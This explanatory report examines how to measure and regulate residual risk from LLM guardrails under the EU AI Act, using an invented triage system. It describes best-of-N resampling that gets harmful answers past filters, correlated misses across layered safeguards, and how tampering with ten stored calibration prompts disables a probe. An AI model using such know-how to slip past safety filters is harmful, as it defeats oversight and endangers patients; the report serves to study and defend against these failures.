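1 − (1 − 0.01)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 attempts and over 99% over 500. A judge's false alarms also accumulate. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it will report at least one success in 63% of runs of 100 attempts, even when every attempt failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks based on many attempts gained disproportionately from these false alarms.

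Real attempts are seldom independent, and an average of 1% can conceal large differences between requests:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Requests that succeed within 1 attempt | Requests that succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% |
| 10% for one request in 10, zero for the rest | 1% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% |

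*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this with data from attacks on several leading models, using 159 harmful requests. The formula worked well for each request separately, but the average success rate over all requests approached 100% much more slowly because a few requests had a very low chance of success. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was an exception because attackers eventually succeeded on every request. Testers therefore need the spread of success rates across requests as well as the average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates that spread from a few attempts per request and uses it to predict the result of many attempts.

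Human attackers can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula implies. A provider can reduce that likelihood by suspending accounts after repeated blocks.

Nurses can get a bad draft past the guardrail without meaning to, by asking for a new draft whenever it blocks one. Suppose the model gets an unusual patient wrong every time and the guardrail misses 10% of those drafts. If the misses are independent, the chance that a bad draft gets through within five requests is 41%. If the guardrail instead always catches the error for nine such patients in ten and always misses it for the tenth, the chance stays at 10% however many drafts the nurse requests. The company can find out which case is closer to the truth by generating several drafts for each test patient.

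Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this on a large scale, without any guardrail. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and recorded the share that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest next token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
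| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of the increase may be due to false alarms. Even if the model never gave a harmful answer, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they don't correct the table for these errors.

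Another model reworded each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Two nurses may likewise describe the same patient in different words, so testing only one description per patient could misrepresent how the system handles that patient.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test on 1,000 requests can't directly measure a failure that affects one request in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such failures from requests that passed the test. A request that passed might still have a 1% chance of producing a bad answer on another try. The paper estimates this chance for every request in the test and looks at how the largest values grow as the number of requests increases.

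In their data, −log Q often fell by roughly the same proportion each time *n* grew tenfold, where Q is the chance of failure that only one request in *n* exceeds. Suppose that one test request in 100 has a failure chance above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a chance above 1%. In natural logarithms, −log Q has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If the pattern continues, it will be about 3.1 for one request in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000, which correspond to failure chances of about 5% and 13%. The company would then expect a deployment with 100,000 requests to include one with a failure chance of about 13%, although it never saw such a request in the test.

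Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to sell a medical product, but a company can still learn from such a forecast that a clean test is not reassuring.

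The method relies on the ten riskiest requests in the test, so an unlucky sample can distort its forecast. Most of the experiments tracked one specific harmful answer, because calculating its probability takes little computing power, and none went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same population as the test and that users don't adapt to the system, so it can't predict what will happen when a hospital starts treating a new group of patients.

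Angell and colleagues made the individual estimates cheaper and more realistic. Instead of waiting for a rare bad answer, they alter the model so that it gives such answers more often, then correct for the change. Each bad answer gets the weight

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

If the altered model gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, so about 500 were enough to estimate a chance of failure of around one in 10,000. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests then predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

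In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to much rarer events by adjusting the model's parameters. They tested it on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probability they could verify. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the altered model seldom produces a particular kind of failure.

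Yang and colleagues distinguish their work from red-teaming because finding an input that makes a model fail doesn't show how often it fails. Their method estimates how often a model fails on one fixed input, so a hospital would still need a realistic sample of patients. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which the triage company probably doesn't have. The model's developer could run the analysis if the company supplied the protocol, the guardrail and a set of typical cases. The developer could estimate the violation rate for each case directly by defining a violation as a draft that breaks the protocol and passes the guardrail.

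### How a measured rate expires

A measured violation rate applies to the system the company tested. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied what happens to a guardrail when its underlying model is replaced. They trained linear probes, which read a model's internal activations, and set each threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts. They then switched to a newer version of the model without changing the probes or their thresholds.

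They examined 18 combinations of model update and dataset. In the first nine, most updates turned a basic text-predicting model into one that follows instructions, and the false-block rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The other nine involved models that already followed instructions or were being trained to do so. Among these, the false-block rate at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. In that one, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe missed rose from 26.2% to 63.5%.

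The area under the curve (AUC), a common check, would not have revealed either change. It depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts, and it moved by less than 0.006 in every case. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. For example, if harmless scores follow a bell curve and 1% of them exceed the threshold, a rise of one standard deviation increases the false-block rate to about 9%.

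Shire and Kim propose a check based on this. After the update, the company rescores the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold and estimates the false-block rate from the average and spread of the new scores. In the first group of updates, across many layers of the models, the check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on the AUC. It correctly cleared 90% of the other cases.

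Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-block rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine cases of the first group, but it didn't always restore the miss rate. In the case with the 15% false-block rate, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. A company can therefore correct the false-block rate with harmless prompts alone, but it needs fresh violations to measure the misses. It also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 with selected harmful ones, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

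The triage guardrail reads text, so a new model wouldn't change the guardrail's score for a given draft, but it would write different drafts. It might make fewer crude errors and more subtle ones. There could then be fewer violations, and the guardrail could miss a larger share of them. A revised protocol, a new hospital or a change in the patients could also make the old rate unreliable, even if the software stayed the same.

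### What a usable report of a rate contains

A statement that the triage guardrail is "90% effective" would be accurate but nearly useless to a hospital. The hospital needs the counts as well as the percentages to work out the uncertainty itself. It needs to know how the company chose the cases, because a rate from drafts that doctors wrote to be difficult can't predict the number of failures on an ordinary day. It also needs separate results for the most dangerous errors, even where the samples are small.

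For the invented system, a usable report might read:

> Between 1 and 31 March, we drew 10,000 drafts at random from three hospitals. Two doctors reviewed each draft, and a third settled disagreements. The guardrail missed 20 of 200 violations (10%; 95% interval 6% to 16%, allowing for several drafts per patient), including 8 of the 10 concerning chest pain. It blocked 294 of 9,800 sound drafts (3%). Violations remained in 0.2% of all drafts. We counted one draft per request and did not test repeated requests or deliberate attacks. Three hospitals are too few to predict the rate in others. These figures apply to guardrail version 2.1 at a threshold of 0.7, with the March version of the language model and the hospitals' current protocol. We will repeat the test by September, or sooner if any of these changes.

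## From a missed violation to harm

A hospital can't use violation rates alone, however carefully reported, to predict how many patients a system will hurt. The legal definition of risk, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of harm with its severity. A filter that misses one violation in ten therefore leaves a very different risk in a triage system than in a tool that drafts marketing emails. This gave lawmakers a good reason not to regulate filter error rates directly, but it leaves providers to work out how often a missed violation injures someone.

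### The chain in the triage example

A bad draft harms a patient only if four things happen. The model breaks the protocol, the guardrail misses the violation, the nurse follows the draft, and the patient suffers as a result. So

serious harms per year = drafts × share in violation × guardrail's miss rate × nurses' miss rate × share that cause serious harm

Each share must come from cases that got past the previous step.

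Suppose the triage company has improved its model and guardrail and now sells to more hospitals. The figures are again invented. Nurses request a million drafts a year, and 0.2% of the drafts break the protocol. The guardrail misses 1.6% of those. When a nurse follows a bad draft, it causes serious harm 1 time in 25.

| | Nurses catch 75% | Nurses catch 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that break the protocol | 2,000 | 2,000 |
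| Bad drafts that the guardrail misses | 32 | 32 |
| Bad drafts that nurses follow | 8 | 24 |
| Serious harms per year | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The company can expect about one serious harm every three years in the first case and about one a year in the second. The change in the nurses' catch rate has the same effect on expected harm as tripling the guardrail's miss rate from 1.6% to 4.8%. The estimate of 32 missed violations is uncertain, since a test on a few hundred violations could give a miss rate of 1.6% when the true number of misses was anywhere from about 12 to 70.

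The guardrail also blocks 0.5% of the 998,000 sound drafts, or 4,990 a year. Each time, the nurse has to work without help, which can delay care. If these false blocks seriously harmed more than about one patient in 15,600, they would do more damage than the 8 bad drafts in the first case.

The company can't check this estimate by counting injuries, because at one injury every three years it would need decades of data. A count of injuries would also leave out violations that have not yet done any damage, like those Cong and colleagues found in a marketing agent's work. The company therefore has to measure the share at each step and multiply the shares, which also multiplies their errors. If each of the four estimated shares were half its true value, the true harm would be 16 times the estimate.

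The first share depends heavily on the model. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models produced 41,944 answers, of which 1,535 (3.7%) were harmful. Google's Gemma models averaged 5.6%, and the largest had the highest rate, so the triage company can't assume that a bigger model will break the protocol less often.

### Filters that fail together

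The company might add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the share of violations that both miss as

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. If each filter misses 5% and their mistakes are independent, ρ is zero and they jointly miss 0.25%, or 5 of the 2,000 violations. If the correlation is 0.5, they miss

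0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 0.02625

or about 2.6%, which is roughly 52 violations. The second filter then only about halves the number of misses, when the company may have expected it to remove 95% of them.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often filters miss the same actions, using 560 actions by AI agents that a guardrail should block. Two Claude models, acting as filters, each missed 10.5% of them. Both models missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4%, more than either model. But the rules and one of the models missed only 1.3% in common, close to the 1.4% expected from independent filters.

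Yang also calculates how many independent layers a combination is worth:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average miss rate of one layer)

The average here is the geometric mean. For the two Claude models, this gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers.

Buying the second model from a different developer doesn't solve the problem. Pairing a Claude model with one from OpenAI or DeepSeek brought little or no clear benefit in Yang's tests. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The developer does seem to matter a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, and in its largest dataset, of 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage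 points more agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so a second model may add less as both improve.

A simple rule, such as blocking any chest-pain draft that doesn't mention an electrocardiogram, could therefore help the triage company more than a second language model. But the rule has to cover the right cases, because Yang's rules missed 53% of 87 actions from areas they were not written for, such as cloud computing. Yang's sample was also too small to prove that the rules and models fail independently, and nobody was trying to defeat both at once.

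Some blind spots seem to be common to language models. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate clinical notes and made a flawed copy of each by adding, altering or removing one fact. They tested eight ways of using a language model to check a note against the consultation transcript. The model scored the flawed note below the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed, compared with 50% for guessing.

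Asking the model several times and taking a vote didn't help much. Having it list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better, but even the more sensitive version of this method flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the complete ones. A triage draft that leaves out the electrocardiogram could get past several such filters for the same reason.

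Each extra filter also adds false blocks, because any one of them can stop an acceptable draft. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that a stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. The separate measurements also underestimated how many attacks would get through, so a company should test its filters together.

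Some filters can send a doubtful case to a person, and their miss rate then depends on whether anyone is available to review it. One of Yang's models flagged 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. A hospital with no senior doctor on duty at night should expect the higher rate during those hours.

### How well people catch the remaining errors

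A nurse can also miss the same violations as the guardrail. Suppose that 1,600 of the 2,000 violations are obvious, such as sending an unconscious patient to the waiting room, and the other 400 look plausible. Nurses alone would catch 90% of the obvious ones and 15% of the plausible ones, or 75% overall. If the guardrail lets through 4 obvious violations and 28 plausible ones, nurses who are just as careful would catch only about 8 of these 32, or 25%.

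If the company had tested nurses on unfiltered drafts, it would have predicted that 8 bad drafts would remain, when the true number is 24. A correlation of only about 0.15 between the guardrail's misses and the nurses' misses accounts for this threefold difference. With miss rates of 1.6% and 25%, the correlation can't exceed 0.22, and at that level nurses would catch nothing that the guardrail had missed.

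Experiments with doctors suggest that a catch rate of 25% is realistic for plausible errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictional cases, with the option of consulting GPT-4o. One group received correct advice, and the other received advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors (NEJM Clinician, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*). About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

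The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives figures closer to a catch rate. The researchers showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The system was simulated and did not involve a language model, but the pressure to accept a confident suggestion is similar.

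Human review can work much better when errors are common and easy to recognise. According to the review *For the record*, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient can tell that the software misheard a word, whereas a triage nurse has to judge whether advice is medically sound, often in a hurry.

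It is unclear whether people can make up for language models' weakness on omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, but *For the record* concludes from simulations that omissions may be particularly hard for people to spot.

Errors would be much rarer in triage than in any of these studies. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the ratings wrong in the main part of their experiment. In the triage example, about one in 31,000 drafts that reach a nurse breaks the protocol. A nurse who reads 6,000 drafts a year would see one about every five years, after thousands of drafts that gave no reason for doubt. The real catch rate could easily be lower than in any trial.

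### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should reduce risks, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements. In the triage example, these risks include the 32 bad drafts that the guardrail misses. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

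Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat this last duty as a requirement to put a notice in the manual. They argue that providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) supports this argument, although the paragraph on automation bias mentions only awareness.

The trial with 44 doctors also suggests that awareness isn't enough, because the flawed advice lowered their scores even though all of them had been trained in AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

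A warning about the specific case may work better than a general one. A trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice was seriously wrong in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and a coloured light showing how reliable the advice on each case was likely to be. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other doctors, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

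The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which of them helped. The light was based on ratings from three other language models. If those models miss the same errors as the one giving the advice, the light could be green for the errors that a doctor most needs to notice.

The triage company controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse sees and how long the shifts are. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, even though the bias occurs at the deployer. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. If the company assumes in its risk estimate that nurses catch 75% of bad drafts, it should therefore tell hospitals about that assumption and the staffing levels at which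 it measured the figure.

The company would struggle to measure the catch rate in normal use because there are only 32 bad drafts a year across all its hospitals. It could instead test nurses on simulated cases, using only errors that the guardrail has missed. Nurses may pay more attention in a simulation, so the measured rate would probably be too high.

Article 14 generally requires two competent people to separately confirm each match made by a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, before anyone acts on the match. Separate checks matter because two people who influence each other make correlated mistakes. If each person misses 25% of false matches, both miss about 6% when their mistakes are independent, but about 16% when the correlation is 0.5. Lawmakers did not extend this rule to triage, where having a second nurse check every draft would be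 expensive and delay care.

### Equal miss rates with unequal harm

Suppose the company can choose among three guardrails for the same 2,000 violations. In some violations, the draft leaves out a routine note, which almost never matters. In others, the draft sends a patient who is having a heart attack to the waiting room. Nurses catch 75% of each kind, but when they follow a draft that sends a heart-attack patient to the waiting room, the patient dies as a result in one case out of ten.

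| Guardrail | Miss rate | Missing notes that get through | Heart attacks that get through | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6% | 30 | 2 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.6% | 2 | 30 | 0.75 |
| C | 3.2% | 63 | 1 | 0.025 |

Guardrails A and B have the same miss rate, but B leads to 15 times as many deaths. Guardrail C misses twice as many violations as A and leads to half as many deaths. A buyer who looked only at miss rates would reject C, although it is the safest of the three. Article 9 requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable, so the company would find C much easier to defend than B.

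The company could reduce the harm without changing the guardrail's miss rate. If nurses repeated the basic checks on every waiting patient after 15 minutes, they would discover some of the heart attacks in time. This would lower the share of followed drafts that cause death.

### Comparison with nurses working alone

The expected 0.75 deaths a year can be compared with the deaths caused by nurses' mistakes when they work without the system. The main argument for this comparison is that patients are better off with whichever process harms fewer of them. If a regulator rejects the safer process, more patients will be harmed, even though nobody will record their injuries as the regulator's fault.

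A fair comparison has to include every error that nurses make while using the system. Suppose nurses make a million decisions a year and, working alone, break the protocol in 1% of them, or 10,000. With the system, they follow 24 bad drafts, decide alone in the 6,958 cases where the guardrail blocks a draft, and wrongly reject one sound draft in a thousand.

| Source of error with the system | Decisions that break the protocol |
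|---|---|
| Nurses follow a bad draft | 24 |
| Nurses make their own mistake after a block | 70 |
| Nurses wrongly reject a sound draft | 993 |
| Total | 1,087 |

In this example, the system prevents almost nine errors in ten. A guardrail with no misses or false blocks would prevent only about 70 more. The company could do far more good by finding out why nurses reject sound drafts. Laux and Ruschemeier note that measures against automation bias can make people distrust correct output. A badly designed warning could therefore easily add more errors to the last group than it removed from the first.

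Trials show why a provider has to test people and the system together. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. A company that compared only these last two results would have greatly overestimated how much the model helped doctors.

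The evidence on triage itself is weaker. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* compared an AI-assisted system with two standard triage methods, with 6,000 patients for each. The AI-assisted system was associated with shorter waits and fewer medical errors, but the study was observational, so something else about the patients or their care may explain these differences.

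One good argument against relying on such comparisons is that a lower total can hide a transfer of harm from one group to another. The system might prevent 500 errors among patients who speak the local language and cause 100 new ones among those who need an interpreter. Errors would fall overall, but the second group would have a strong complaint, particularly since the Act also protects people against discrimination. Another argument is that an average taken over a year without a major failure would leave out the chance that one faulty update gives the same wrong advice in every hospital at once.

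The provider can also choose a baseline that makes its product look better, such as an understaffed department at night. If the hospital could achieve the same improvement by hiring two more nurses, the comparison is weak evidence that it needs the system.

The baseline may get worse over time, too. The European Parliament warned, in a passage that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, that people who rely on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". After ten years with the system, nurses might make more errors without it than they do today. The system would then look better by comparison, even though it had partly caused the decline. The company should therefore measure nurses' unaided performance before launch and keep that figure as one of its baselines.

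These objections are reasons to make the comparison more carefully, with separate results for each group of patients and each serious hazard. The errors of the existing process still need to be counted, because a hospital that rejects the system has to triage its patients another way.

The comparison doesn't show whether the system complies with the Act, though, because Article 9's duty to reduce risk through design has no exception for systems that outperform people. The company in the example could show that nurses make about a ninth as many errors with its system as without it, but it could still be in breach if it hadn't made a simple change to the screen that would stop nurses from rejecting so many sound drafts.

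## Who decides which residual risk is acceptable

Suppose the triage company has made every feasible improvement, and its system still causes a serious injury about once every three years. Article 9 requires the residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who decides this. In practice, the provider decides first. An outside assessor checks some systems before they go on sale, public authorities can reopen the question afterwards, and courts make the final decision.

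### Assessment before sale

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the European Union's 2026 amendments set out three routes:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment | The provider alone |
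| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |

A firm that sells recruitment software therefore decides for itself whether its residual risk is acceptable. It checks its own documents, declares that the system conforms and starts selling. The Commission may extend outside assessment to such systems, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

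A notified body would normally assess the triage company's product, because it is probably a medical device. Under the amended Article 43, the assessment covers the company's quality management as well as the product. The notified body can ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's are inadequate. If it found that the guardrail missed 8 of 10 violations concerning chest pain, it could refuse a certificate even if the company considered the overall miss rate acceptable. The amendments also classify notified bodies by technology, so the company will eventually need one with expertise in both medical devices and generative AI. Bodies that already certify products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

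### Authorities, fines and courts

National market surveillance authorities can examine a system already on sale, even if it is certified, if they suspect it presents a risk. The Act's test comes from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could do harm "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable". The authority therefore judges for itself what is acceptable. Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still presents such a risk, the authority must require the company to remove the risk.

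Under the amendments, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It would supervise a model developer that sold its own recruitment tool, for example. It would not supervise the triage company, because that company licenses its model from another developer and the rule excludes products covered by EU safety law.

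The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For a company with a yearly turnover of €7.3 billion, that is up to €1 million a day.

The compliance guide Agent Liability EU sets out three levels of fine. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including Article 9, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. For large companies the limit is whichever figure is higher, and for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, for the second and third levels. If the triage company is a small firm with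 a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine for breaching Article 9 is €1.2 million, which would probably hurt it less than an order to withdraw its only product.

A company can challenge a national authority's decision in that country's courts, which can refer questions about the Act's meaning to the EU's Court of Justice. Challenges to the AI Office's decisions go to the EU's own courts, and the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Injured patients can also sue for compensation. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat a product as defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court could find the triage system defective even after the provider, the notified body and the authority had all accepted its risk.

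### The draft standard on risk management

The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn Article 9 into a procedure that companies can follow. The result so far is a 71-page draft, prEN 18228, dated May 2026. The free sample in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* includes the introduction, the table of contents and many of the definitions, but only the headings of the requirements clauses.

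The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A company could therefore follow it fully and still not know whether a miss rate of 1% or 10% is low enough.

Its definition of acceptable risk still limits the company's freedom. A risk is acceptable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society". The definition does not include the company's own appetite for risk, so an assessor could object to a criterion based only on what the product could achieve or what the company could afford. But nobody has recorded society's view on how many heart attacks a triage system may miss, so the company has to infer it from other evidence, such as the error rates that hospitals tolerate in nurses or the limits for similar devices.

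The draft also treats "tolerable risk" as a synonym for acceptable risk. Teichmann's reading of the Act depends on separating the two, because it places high-risk systems in a middle category that society tolerates only while providers keep reducing the risk. The draft's single definition doesn't support that reading, but it doesn't rule it out either, since the duty to reduce risk comes from Article 9 itself.

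"State of the art" means the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note equates it with what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice" and repeats the Commission's earlier point that experimental research doesn't have to count. The definition doesn't remove Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry that good practice will come to mean whatever the largest firms do.

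The headings outline how a provider must set its criteria. Management adopts a policy for establishing them, and the provider then follows one process to set and update the criteria for individual residual risks and another to set the criterion for overall residual risk. An annex covers the objective evidence for the criteria, which the draft defines as data from observation, measurement, tests or other means. For the triage company, this evidence could include the trial of nurses with and without the system.

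A note in the draft describes consultation as useful for ensuring that different views count when a provider defines its criteria. Those consulted can include people the system affects, or groups that represent them, such as patients' organisations. The draft brings back an idea that lawmakers left out of Article 9, although a note to a definition doesn't create a duty.

The provider evaluates each residual risk after adding its controls, checks that the controls are complete, and then evaluates the overall residual risk. According to another note, the overall risk must be acceptable under reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as in intended use. The triage company therefore can't leave out the harm that occurs when a nurse enters a child's symptoms. The draft doesn't require a number for severity, so a company could grade harms as "minor" or "critical". Grades like these make it harder to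 add many small risks together, and the headings don't show how providers should do so.

### Interference with rights

The draft differs most from older safety standards in how it treats fundamental rights. The German technical association VDE compares it with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which focuses on physical safety. Providers must now also set criteria for when a risk of discrimination or a breach of privacy is acceptable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports an analysis by the Commission's research centre, which found that no other standards for this family of EU product laws have to cover fundamental rights in this way, and that covering them poses new problems for assessors.

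In the draft, harm includes any "interference" with a fundamental right, defined as an impairment of the protection that the right provides. The person need not suffer any loss or even know about the interference. Reading someone's private data without their consent is alone an interference.

This changes the calculation for the triage company. A draft that wrongly sends a heart patient to the waiting room does no harm if the nurse notices the mistake. But if a draft includes details from an unrelated patient's record, the nurse has already read them by the time the draft is deleted. Human review does little to reduce harm from this kind of violation, so the rate of harm is close to the rate at which such drafts get past the guardrail.

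The draft distinguishes absolute rights from qualified rights, which can lawfully be limited under certain conditions. Its annex on fundamental rights covers how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for interferences. A provider could hardly define an acceptable rate of interference with an absolute right, since the draft's definition allows none. For a qualified right, the provider would presumably have to show that the legal conditions for limiting it are met. A low failure rate wouldn't show this, and the question is more for lawyers than for engineers.

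### Standards and guidance in December 2026

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems cited in the Official Journal so far. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That month, the European Parliament described the other standards as still in development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

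A provider that follows EN 18286 can expect authorities to presume that it meets Article 17, on quality management, but not that its residual risk is acceptable under Article 9. The lack of other standards cited in the Official Journal also affects who does the assessment, because biometric providers that can't rely on a standard or a Commission specification need a notified body.

prEN 18228 could still change considerably. The national standards bodies have been collecting comments, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page gives 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the period for Germany. The quality-management draft failed to get enough votes at the same stage and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from Europe's trade union confederation. It reached the Official Journal about nine months after its comment period closed. At the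 same pace, the risk management standard would arrive in August 2027, four months before the first high-risk rules apply.

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), was at the same stage in May 2026. It states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and offers no "guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. These statements are the clearest sign so far that the standards will accept filters that fail against some attacks. The draft has headings for risk acceptance and for acceptance criteria in testing, but its introduction gives no failure rate.

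The Commission also has to publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include risk management and accuracy. The amendments set no date for these guidelines. The triage company will need guidance on combining the Act with product law, for which the amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027. Gasiola and colleagues point out that no official document, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines, has presented a method for calculating risk.

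Some people object to private standards bodies having so much influence over questions about rights. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Should providers set their own limits?

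Providers usually know most about their systems. The triage company knows which drafts its guardrail misses, how many good drafts a stricter threshold would block and how nurses respond. A regulator would have to collect the same information for triage, exam marking, credit scoring and dozens of other uses before it could choose sensible limits. Those limits might soon be out of date.

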